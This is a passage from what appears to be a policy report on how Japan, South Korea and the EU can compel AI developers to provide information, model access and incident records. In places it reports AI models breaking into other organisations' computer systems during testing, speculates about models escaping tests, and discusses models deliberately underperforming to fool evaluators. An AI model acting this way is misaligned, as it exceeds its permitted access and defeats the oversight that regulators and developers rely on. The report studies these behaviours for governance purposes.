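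The government's only remaining means of pressure was publicity, which Onoda used when she told reporters that X had not responded. Publicity can work well on a company whose customers or suppliers might leave. But X had already faced two weeks of criticism from around the world, and one more complaint probably made little difference to its reputation.

The main objection to a duty without penalties is that a company with little to lose can ignore it. X faced no fine in Japan for staying silent, while a detailed answer could have given its critics new material. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had meanwhile restricted access to Grok, and such restrictions lose a company users. xAI's announcement also suggests that legal prohibitions mattered to the company. Kaneko reported, without naming the places, that besides the general block on editing, xAI stopped users from generating images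 of people in revealing clothing in places "where it's illegal". A government's request alone would not have brought a country under that restriction.

Many governments were pressing X at the same time, so nobody can tell how much Japan's written request contributed, if at all, to xAI's decision to introduce its block. India said on 11 January that X had removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts after Indian complaints. France's commissioner for children said on 13 January that she had referred the images to prosecutors. xAI announced the block on 14 January.

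The reason for X's silence is equally unclear. The company may have felt free to ignore Japan, or it may have been overwhelmed and dealt first with the governments that could fine or block it. The second explanation would also count against a duty without penalties, because Japan would have had to wait while X answered those governments. Deciding between the two explanations would require the dates and contents of X's replies to each government, or a case in which only Japan requested information.

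### The plan to add penalties

The Japanese government's draft AI plan of mid-2026, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, still proposed to make Article 16 studies more flexible, while promising to keep the law under review. In October a working group began discussing changes to the law. 日本時事新聞 reported that its members said voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but not in others, and that one thought it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another pointed out that Article 16 refers to cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed. It is therefore doubtful whether officials can use it to ask about a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

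In an outline on 18 November, the group acknowledged that some businesses had not cooperated with an Article 16 investigation, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The outline named neither the businesses nor the investigation, so it does not show that X was one of them. It also did not give the number of companies that had cooperated, and the group was arguing for stronger powers. Even so, the outline is firmer evidence than the Grok episode that companies disregard the duty.

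The outline proposes what it calls "indirect" penalties. The state could punish a company for refusing to report when asked or for disobeying an order, but not for developing AI or even for neglecting safety measures. Providers of highly capable AI would also have to report serious harm. The same rules would apply to foreign services with enough users in Japan. The outline advises caution about placing equal duties on companies that only build someone else's model into a product, and it says that officials should take trade secrets into account.

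The working group had heard from six companies a week earlier. Anthropic told it that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for frontier developers only. Google wanted any duty to report incidents limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to demand no more than it needed. It also warned that if the rules did not reach foreign services, the burden would fall on companies in Japan. The same could happen if answering is voluntary, because a Japanese start-up that depends on good relations with the ministries will probably answer their questions, while a large foreign competitor can more easily ignore them.

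On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill to amend the Act, and the government wants to finalise the bill and submit it to parliament soon (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) lists the proposed penalties as fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies that disobey orders and up to a year in prison for individuals. Officials could also inspect companies' premises. The outline of 18 November did not include these figures, and parliament could change them. Such a fine would be small for the largest developers, so inspections and the threat of prison would probably do more to make them answer.

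However, the new powers might not have helped with Grok. The working group's outline limits them to cases where people misuse AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, nuclear or similar weapons, or where an AI system behaves unexpectedly and seriously disrupts society. It leaves other harms to existing laws and guidelines. If the bill keeps those limits and users make the same kind of images again, the Cabinet Office will probably still have to rely on X's willingness to answer.

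## South Korea's fact-finding power and its suspension

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, officials can order an AI company to hand over documents and can enter its offices to look for them. Japan's Cabinet Office lacked these powers when it wrote to X. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The day before, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces it, said it would hardly use these powers for at least a year.

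The powers come from Article 40, on "fact-finding investigations". The ministry added the article on 21 November 2024, the day a parliamentary subcommittee approved the bill, according to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*. Officials told lawmakers they needed it for problems such as deepfake crimes, and the subcommittee reportedly passed it without much discussion. An unnamed parliamentary aide complained that the state could now "arbitrarily investigate companies whenever it wants".

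Article 40 is narrower than the aide feared, and it is poorly suited to investigating deepfake crimes. The people who make illegal deepfakes are users, and the Act imposes no duties on users. The ministry can investigate whether the company behind an image generator labelled the images as AI-made, but a label does little to help the person whose face appears in them.

### What sets off an investigation

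The ministry may investigate when it discovers or suspects a breach of certain duties, or when somebody reports or complains of one, according to Kang, who analysed the Act in February 2025. It does not have to wait for harm. The possible breach must concern one of three sets of duties:

- **Labelling.** Companies that offer generative AI must mark its output as AI-generated, and must do so clearly if people could mistake the output for reality.
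- **Safety of the largest models.** Companies must identify, assess and reduce a model's risks, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. This applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations), if they also use cutting-edge technology and could broadly affect people's fundamental rights.
- **High-impact AI.** The Act uses this term for systems that could seriously affect life, safety or rights in listed areas such as health care, nuclear safety, hiring and lending. Companies that provide them need a risk management plan, a way to explain results, measures to protect users, and human oversight. They must also keep records of these measures for five years, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by a Seoul law firm.

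A death or a crime involving AI is therefore not enough by itself for the ministry to investigate. Suppose the ministry wanted the six months of misuse logs from the earlier example, after a user planned an attack with a chatbot's help. If the chatbot ran on one of the largest models, officials could ask for the logs if they suspected that the developer's monitoring was inadequate. If it ran on a smaller model and had no high-impact use, they could investigate only the labelling, and the logs would have little relevance to that.

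Loss of control fits the safety duty better. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the duty is meant to prevent major damage if a highly advanced system becomes uncontrollable. If a model that met all three conditions broke out of a test, the developer could expect questions about its risk assessments and its response to the incident.

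The implementing rules exclude systems from the high-impact category if a person takes part in the final decision, according to Digital Today. A bank could say that its loan officers make the final decisions even if they approve nearly everything the system recommends. Officials would need the bank's records to check, but they would first need grounds to suspect that the system was high-impact.

### What a company must provide

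Once it has grounds, the ministry can order the company to submit relevant data, or it can send officials to investigate. They may enter offices and other business sites to examine "books, documents, other data, or objects", in Kang's translation. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* adds that the officials must follow the established procedures for administrative investigations.

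Risk assessments, incident records and labelling instructions would clearly be relevant data. It is less clear whether officials could test a model themselves. A server might count as an "object", but a power to inspect a server is much narrower than a right to run experiments on the model it holds. Neither Kang nor the Future of Privacy Forum mentions a power to question employees under oath.

If the ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. For most companies, a suspension would cost far more than the fines in Article 43, which go up to 30 million won (about $21,000).

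### Whether a company can refuse

Law firms disagree about whether Article 43 allows a fine for refusing an investigation. Cooley includes "refusing government inspections" among the grounds for a fine. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) lists only three grounds: failing to tell users in advance that a service uses AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order that follows an investigation. Kang and Future of Privacy Forum and an article by the law firm Lee & Ko published by Chambers (2025) list the same three.

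Those four accounts predate a January 2026 amendment, but it does not seem to explain the difference. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes changes to the national AI committee, a definition of training data and a legal basis for research institutes. Shin & Kim's guide of February 2026, written after the amendment, still lists no fine for refusing an inspection. A company probably cannot be fined for the refusal itself, but only for later disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation.

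| Duty | Who has it | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI | Companies that offer such products | A fine |
| Labelling AI-generated output | Companies that offer generative AI | An order, then a fine for disobeying it |
| Safety measures for the largest models | Companies that operate them | An order, then a fine for disobeying it |
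| Risk management and records for high-impact AI | Companies that provide it | An order, then a fine for disobeying it |
| Appointing a domestic representative | Foreign companies above a certain size | A fine |
| Submitting data and admitting officials | Any company under investigation | Probably no fine |

This is a serious weakness, because the ministry can issue an order only if its investigation has established a violation. The ministry can check labels itself by using the service and looking at the output. But the developer holds the evidence about its model's safety testing, and withholding that evidence may prevent the order that would expose the developer to a fine.

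The ministry might get around this by treating a missing document as a violation in itself. Providers of high-impact AI must keep records, and operators of the largest models must submit their results, so officials could order a company to correct the omission and fine it if it still refused. This would not work for material that the Act does not require companies to keep or submit, such as staff emails about a decision to release a model.

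Even where a fine is possible, the maximum is only 0.003% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won. Japan's proposed fine for disobeying orders is about thirty times as large.

### Companies within reach, including foreign ones

The power covers every "AI business operator", meaning any company, organisation, individual or public body that develops and provides AI, or that offers products or services using somebody else's AI. One company can do both, as in Shin & Kim's example of a company that builds its own generative AI and also sells a loan-screening service. The Act exempts AI used solely for national defence or security.

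A company that only uses an AI product it has bought is not an operator. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) argues that the ministry's rules wrongly treat business customers as "users" whom developers must protect, even though these customers often have substantial control over how a system operates. If such a customer counts as a user, Article 40 does not apply to it. Investigators would then face the same problem as in the earlier case of the financial advisory firm, where neither the developer nor the firm had all the evidence. The ministry's guidelines for classifying companies are not legally binding, as IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes, so a company could contest its classification.

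The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign operator with no address or office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four conditions, which International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, sets out:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
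- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine for disobeying one of the ministry's orders to stop or correct a violation.

The last condition applies to smaller companies only after they have defied the ministry, so until then officials may have nobody in Korea to write to.

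Cooley says that the representative must answer government inquiries. Shin & Kim describe a narrower role, which is to submit the safety results for the largest models, ask the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and support the measures that high-impact AI requires. On the narrower reading, a representative could deliver the annual paperwork and tell officials to send any further questions to head office, which Korean inspectors have no power to enter. The company would still have to answer an order for data, but the ministry would have little means of enforcing the order.

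South Korea's privacy law had a similar problem because it let foreign companies name unrelated third parties as their agents, which one lawmaker called "formal" compliance. Since April 2025, foreign companies with a Korean business unit have had to name that unit as their agent and supervise it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### The start-ups' objection

Korean start-ups worried much less about the fine than about the investigation. In April 2025 the ministry met small companies to discuss the enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in the Act's details. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* quotes an unnamed founder or manager, who said that a malicious complaint would force a start-up to divert staff and time to answering officials. The speaker said that start-ups have no legal department and that "this process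 alone could destroy a startup in an instant".

The labelling duty made this fear more reasonable, because it is easy to accuse a company of breaking that duty. Another participant described a start-up that sells AI video editing to a film producer. If the start-up labels its output and the producer removes the label, the start-up might still be liable. A competitor could then send the ministry an unlabelled clip, and the start-up would have to prove that it had labelled the clip.

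But Article 40 allows the ministry to investigate after a complaint without requiring it to. Officials could ask the start-up for a short written explanation and close the case. Nobody had yet used the power, so the start-ups were predicting its effects, and they offered no figures for how often competitors make false complaints under similar laws. They could fairly say that nothing obliged officials to settle for a written explanation. A rule that officials must first ask in writing, and may visit a small company only if the answer is inadequate, would have met most of the objection.

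### From promised exceptions to a grace period

The ministry first responded at the April meeting, where it reportedly said that the decree might exempt some cases from investigation but gave no criteria. One participant objected that officials could interpret the exceptions as they liked. Shin & Kim's and the International Trade Administration's guides to the final decree mention no such exceptions, and the ministry seems to have relied on a delay instead.

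The delay originally covered only fines. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time*, reported that in June 2025 the ministry told the new president's planning team it might suspend fines for some time. In October Hwang Jeonga, a Democratic Party lawmaker, asked for a grace period of about three years for start-ups that would also cover investigations. According to Asia Economy's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*, the science minister, Bae Kyunghoon, replied that start-ups felt "significant pressure" over investigations and that he was considering the request. In its November announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the ministry still promised a grace period of at least a year for fines.

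On 21 January 2026 the ministry extended the grace period to investigations. For at least a year it would open an investigation only in extremely exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Shin & Kim say the grace period also covers corrective orders. Hwang had asked for special treatment for start-ups, but the ministry applied the grace period to every company, including the largest foreign developers, which have large legal teams.

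Companies still have to comply with the Act during this time. The ministry opened a help desk, run through a software industry association, where they can ask what the law requires. It keeps their questions confidential and lets them ask anonymously. The help desk is a sensible way to find out which rules confuse companies, but it is unlikely to reveal which companies are breaking them, because a company that wants to hide a violation doesn't have to contact it.

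### What the delay does to the power

The Act lets officials act on a suspicion, before anybody is hurt. During the grace period they will usually wait until the harm is serious, so the power has become mainly a way to investigate accidents rather than prevent them. Nobody died when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. If they had broken into a Korean company's systems instead, the ministry could have decided that the case was not exceptional enough to investigate, even though the evidence would have been useful for preventing a worse one.

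Officials may also need an investigation to learn whether a case qualifies. If a patient dies after a hospital follows an AI system's advice, it may be unclear what part the system played. The company's records could settle the question, but the ministry would have to decide whether to demand them before knowing what they contain. The ministry can demand them because the grace period is its own policy and the examples it gave are not exhaustive, though officials might hesitate after promising companies a year's grace.

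Even under a strict reading, sexual deepfakes could qualify because they violate human rights. If Korean users made images like the ones Grok made of Japanese women, the ministry could immediately ask the company about its labelling. But it could not use Article 40 to ask why the safeguards had failed unless the model was also subject to the safety duty.

Because of the five-year rule on records, an investigator in 2027 could still examine a high-impact system's risk management plan from early 2026. But under a retention period like Anthropic's, most ordinary conversations from the grace period would already have been deleted.

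A good argument for waiting is that it would have been unfair to fine companies before they could know exactly what the law required. In August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect, the ministry was still consulting on a notice that would explain how to fulfil the safety duty. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, asked the ministry to postpone the notice until it had finished revising the Act.

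That is a stronger reason to delay fines, and perhaps orders, than to delay requests for facts, which could have helped the ministry write better rules. The ministry could have sent short written questions to the few companies with the largest models, promised not to fine them for the answers, and left start-ups alone. It would also have learned whether foreign developers answer and what it can do if they don't.

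Other Korean authorities have continued to investigate. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the privacy law, planned on-site inspections of AI services for 2025. In February of that year, it announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of that law, according to Future of Privacy Forum. However, the commission is concerned with personal data, and AI models can also pose dangers that don't involve mishandling it.

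It is unclear whether the science ministry has opened an investigation under the exception. Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration report none, but Shin & Kim wrote less than three weeks after the grace period began, and neither guide was meant to track cases.

The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, but the ministry promised "at least" a year and may extend it. The law may also change before then. Park reports that the presidential council on AI strategy has called for amendments, and MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that the ministry has started an early review with industry, academics and civil society. If the review leaves Article 43 as it is, officials will be able to start asking questions in 2027, and companies will probably still be able to refuse to answer without being fined.

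## The European Union's powers to demand documents and model access

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for refusing a demand for documents or model access. General-purpose models are those that can do many different kinds of task, and the Commission supervises their developers through its AI Office. In South Korea, a refusal would probably cost a company nothing.

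The Commission could not use its powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

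### From dialogue to fines

The Act sets out the main powers in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101. Several of these articles refer to "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

| Step | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Discuss its concerns with the developer | Before a request for information, access or measures, if the AI Office chooses |
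| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | When it needs them to check whether the developer complies with the Act |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance, safeguards, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
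| Fine (Article 101) | Fine the developer | After it has sent preliminary findings and heard the developer's reply |

If the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model without first requesting documents. It might do so after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission only has to consult the AI Board first, on which the member states sit.

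The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's FAQ answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Article 101 does not list refusing a dialogue among the grounds for a fine, so a company can decline one. But if a developer takes part in a structured dialogue and offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

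Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it, so a developer that blocks the evaluation also blocks the request. South Korea's law has a similar weakness. The gap matters less in the EU because the Commission can fine the developer for refusing access. It can also request that the developer restrict or withdraw the model, which Article 93 allows without an evaluation.

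### What a request must state, and who answers for it

When the Commission requests information under Article 91, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Unlike South Korea's ministry, the Commission does not need to suspect a violation to make a request.

The developer or its representative in the EU must reply. If the developer is a company, the people authorised to represent it by law or by its statutes must reply on its behalf. Lawyers may reply for a client, but the client remains "fully responsible" if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading, and can be fined even if the law firm made the mistake.

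The Commission can ask for the documents the Act requires developers to draw up, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. Whether this would cover the six months of misuse logs in the earlier example depends on the model. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks and track serious incidents, and the logs would help to show whether they had. For other models, misuse logs have little to do with the duties that WSGR lists, which concern technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright and a summary of the training data.

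Article 91 applies only to developers, so in the earlier example of the financial advisory firm, the AI Office could use it to question the developer of the underlying model but not the firm. Articles 91 to 93 also do not mention entering premises or questioning employees under oath. The unannounced inspections described in *Regulating AI Agents* come from separate rules on AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a loan-screening tool. To learn why an engineer approved a release, the AI Office would have to ask the company and rely on its answer or its internal documents.

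### Access to the model

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, which let other software send prompts to a model and receive its answers, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission set out the remaining details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), an online edition by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

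Besides an API, the Commission can order access to:

- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the state of the system while testers interact with it, which they may inspect and modify;
- whatever the developer's own employees can use, at every level.

The order must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline, and it may set a minimum speed for the connection. The developer must not impose constraints that "materially impede" the test. For instance, it could not offer a connection so slow that testers could send only a few prompts an hour.

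*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, explains why access through an API may not be enough. When METR, a group that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's o3, it warned that its set-up would not reliably have caught a model that deliberately underperformed. Testers with the weights can look for signs of this inside the model. Uuk also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to a version without safety measures, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. The final regulation does not mention such versions, but it requires access to all elements of the model that the evaluation needs, which could include one.

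The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the testers, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Uuk supports this because a developer that watched the tests could adjust the model to pass them. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe) opposes it in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It argues that companies use logs to monitor security, and that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect those models against cyberattacks. It would prefer the Commission to test in a controlled environment with the logs left on.

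The association wrote this in April 2026, and the Hugging Face breach in July strengthened its objection. If a model broke out of a test during a Commission evaluation while logging was off, investigators might lack the record needed to find out how. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own log, which the regulation doesn't require, or by switching off only the logs that reveal its test questions.

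Access to weights carries another risk, because each copy is one more place they could be stolen from. The regulation lets the Commission decide whether to take a copy or test on the developer's own machines. Testing on the company's premises, as Ezell and colleagues suggested, would usually be safer, but the company could more easily watch the tests.

Few officials are available to do this work. The AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The office will probably depend on outsiders for complicated tests.

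### Rules for independent experts

The Commission can appoint experts directly from the scientific panel, through an open call, or under the EU's procurement rules. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must take into account any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider the expert's previous evaluations for the Commission and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, though a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

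Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security measures throughout their appointment. The Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information.

Other EU bodies have stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Uuk points out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority makes its experts declare five years of interests. He nonetheless suggests letting experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few others know how to test these models. He also suggests banning experts from joining a developer for 12 months afterwards, so that they don't write favourable reports in the hope of a job. The regulation contains no such ban, so an expert could join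 a developer a month after evaluating its model.

### The maximum fine for refusing

Commentators disagree about the maximum fine for withholding information. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, and gives the same figures for refusing access to a model. These figures are wrong. Article 101 has one maximum for every kind of violation by a developer of a general-purpose model, which is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article expressly applies this to a developer that intentionally or negligently:

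- fails to comply with a request under Article 91;
- supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to give access for an evaluation.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, a law firm's guide, also gives 3% or €15 million. Christoph's lower figures match those in Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems, as a chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows.

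For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the higher figure of €15 million applies, which is 15% of its turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3%, or €600 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. On Christoph's figures, the maximum for withholding information would have been €7.5 million for the smaller company and €200 million for the larger one.

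The difference affects whether a company would gain by refusing. If the fine for refusing were a third of the fine for the violation it concealed, a developer hiding a serious violation might prefer to pay the smaller fine. When both have the same maximum, it can't count on saving money by refusing. The actual fine may still be far below the maximum, because the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

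It is less clear what happens if a company pays a fine and still refuses to comply. Other EU laws on digital services let the Commission charge a company repeatedly until it complies. The AI Act and the implementing regulation both mention such "periodic penalty payments", but Uuk noticed that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be. The final regulation did not fix this. The Commission could presumably send a new request and fine the company again for ignoring it, but it would have to repeat the procedure each time.

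### How the Commission must protect secrets

A developer cannot refuse a request merely because the answer contains a trade secret. But Article 78 of the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers. They must keep the data secure and delete it once they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate protection.

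*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a similar division throughout the Act, in which more sensitive information goes to fewer people. For example, the public gets a summary of a model's training data, while the authorities get more detailed material in confidence.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because officials must meet a "strictly necessary" test while a company can often block access just by asserting that something is secret. Part of this criticism relies on a quoted clause that is not in the Article, under which confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement". However, the Article does include the "strictly necessary" test, and a developer could use it to argue that a random sample of its misuse logs would be as useful to officials as the full six months.

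In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the implementing regulation lets the Commission require a company to justify its confidentiality claim for each document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it has removed. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

Deciding what to show the company under investigation is harder. Suppose the Commission's case against one developer relies partly on documents from a competitor. Once the accused developer has received the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the file. The Commission must give it every document mentioned in the findings, with the competitor's secrets blacked out.

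A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the accused developer may normally read the whole file without redactions. The developer gives the Commission their names in advance. They may not share what they read, even with the developer, and the Commission can require them to read it at its own offices. Until three years after the investigation ends, any of them who goes to work for the developer or a competitor must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the file.

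The arrangement protects the competitor, but the accused developer's own engineers may see only a redacted version of the competitor's evidence, even though they might be the quickest to spot a mistake in it. The outside advisers have one week to ask the Commission for a version they can show their client. The Commission agrees only in exceptional cases, when that version is essential to the defence. In exceptional cases it may also withhold a document from the outside advisers.

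### Industry's objections and the final text

CCIA Europe responded to a draft the Commission published on 12 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) quotes several of the draft's provisions, so they can be compared with the final regulation.

| Subject | What the association objected to | What the final regulation provides |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days. It wanted four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
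| Length of the answer | A limit of 50 pages, with no exceptions | The same |
| Staff-level access | "All levels of access granted to employees" | Still allowed. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Logging | An order to "disable and remove" it | An order to "disable" it |
| Live data sent through an API | No chance for the developer to suggest a secure method | The Commission "may invite" suggestions |
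| Choice of experts | No way for the developer to object | The developer may submit "reasoned observations" |
| Reopening a closed case | Possible "at any time" | Those words are gone, but the list of grounds is still open-ended |
| Disclosing material a company calls secret | One week to object | The same |
| Interim measures | A power that the association considered unlawful | The same |

The Commission's concessions were mostly procedural, and it kept its powers. Developers got an extra week to defend themselves, one week less than the association wanted, but they can ask for more time before the deadline. The complaint about the 50-page limit is weaker than it sounds. At up to 4,700 characters per page, the limit allows 235,000 characters, about the length of a short book, and supporting evidence in annexes doesn't count.

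The 21 days apply only to preliminary findings, when the Commission has already gathered its evidence. Neither the Act nor the regulation sets a minimum time for answering a request for information or giving access to a model. The Commission sets those deadlines case by case and must take the company's interests into account.

The association won developers the right to complain about an expert, but not to veto one. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the developer's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, a demanding standard. The association had also feared that an expert who evaluated several competing developers might carry secrets between them. The regulation does not forbid experts from evaluating competitors, but the Commission must now take an expert's earlier appointments into account.

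Some of the association's requests also conflict. It wanted fewer people to see the documents in the Commission's file, but it also wanted stronger rights of defence for developers under investigation. Restricting access helps a developer whose secrets are in the file of a case against another company, but an accused developer needs to see as much of the evidence as possible. The arrangement for outside advisers is a reasonable compromise, and the association's own members might want to keep it if the Commission accused them.

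#### Interim measures

The most serious dispute is over the Commission's power to act before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

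CCIA Europe argues that the AI Act allows such orders only against AI systems, not against general-purpose models, and that an implementing regulation cannot add a power that the Act lacks. The argument has some force, because Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and "procedural safeguards" for fines, and an order to keep a model off the market does not obviously fit either description. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation only lets it act faster. A developer that received an interim order could ask the EU's courts to decide.

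The association also complains that the regulation gives developers no right to be heard before an interim order. It wanted developers to have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's general regulation on product checks. Developers of general-purpose models already have those rights under Article 94 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*). These rights may not help much here, because Article 18 makes an exception for urgent decisions and interim orders are issued because a matter is urgent.

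Uuk, by contrast, thought the power too narrow. He wanted the Commission to be able to order interim measures after proceedings had opened too, because investigating a complex model could take a long time and the danger might appear partway through. The final text still allows these measures only before proceedings open.

### Whether a company can refuse to incriminate itself

The AI Act's articles on requests and fines do not mention a right to silence. The closest guide is EU competition law, under which the Commission has long investigated and fined companies, and which gives them a narrow right to refuse. Kmiecik, Burton and Gordley (2025), in *Cartels 2025*, explain that a company may decline to answer a question if the answer might be a direct admission of an infringement. It must still hand over the documents and information the Commission requests, even if they help to prove the infringement.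 Van Cleynenbreugel (2024), in *The Right to Avoid Self-incrimination*, adds that the scope of the right remains unsettled even in competition cases.

If the courts applied the same rule to the AI Act, the AI Office could ask a developer when it first noticed that a model had broken out of a test. It could also demand the incident report and staff messages about the incident. But it could not make the developer answer "Did you fail to reduce a systemic risk?" Questions about reasons would be harder to classify. If the AI Office asked why the developer waited three weeks to report an incident, an honest answer might amount to a confession.

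People have stronger protection than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice recognised a right to silence for individuals facing administrative penalties of a criminal nature. Weiss notes that the court did not apply the narrower approach to companies that it took in *Orkem v Commission* (1989). The ruling probably does little to help an AI developer, because Article 101 punishes companies, not their employees. It could matter if an employee's answers exposed them to a penalty under another law.

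In October 2025 the Administrative Court in Berlin held that a publisher, as a legal entity, could not rely on the right to refuse to provide information in Germany's data protection act, according to Clyde & Co's *You have the right to remain silent* (2026). The court upheld a data protection authority's order that the publisher disclose how far it had shared customer data with advertising partners. The ruling does not bind the EU's courts.

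Giving access to a model is more like handing over a document than answering a question, because the weights exist before the Commission asks for them and the model's behavior in a test is not a statement by the company. A developer therefore probably could not refuse the Commission's testers access on the ground that they might find proof of a violation.

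## The EU's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins on 30 July, three days before the European Commission could use its powers to demand information from AI developers. The break-ins at both companies were the first safety incidents to test those powers.

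### The break-ins and how they came out

DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems without OpenAI's help. In mid-July, Hugging Face announced that AI agents were responsible but that it did not know which model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents had taken tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

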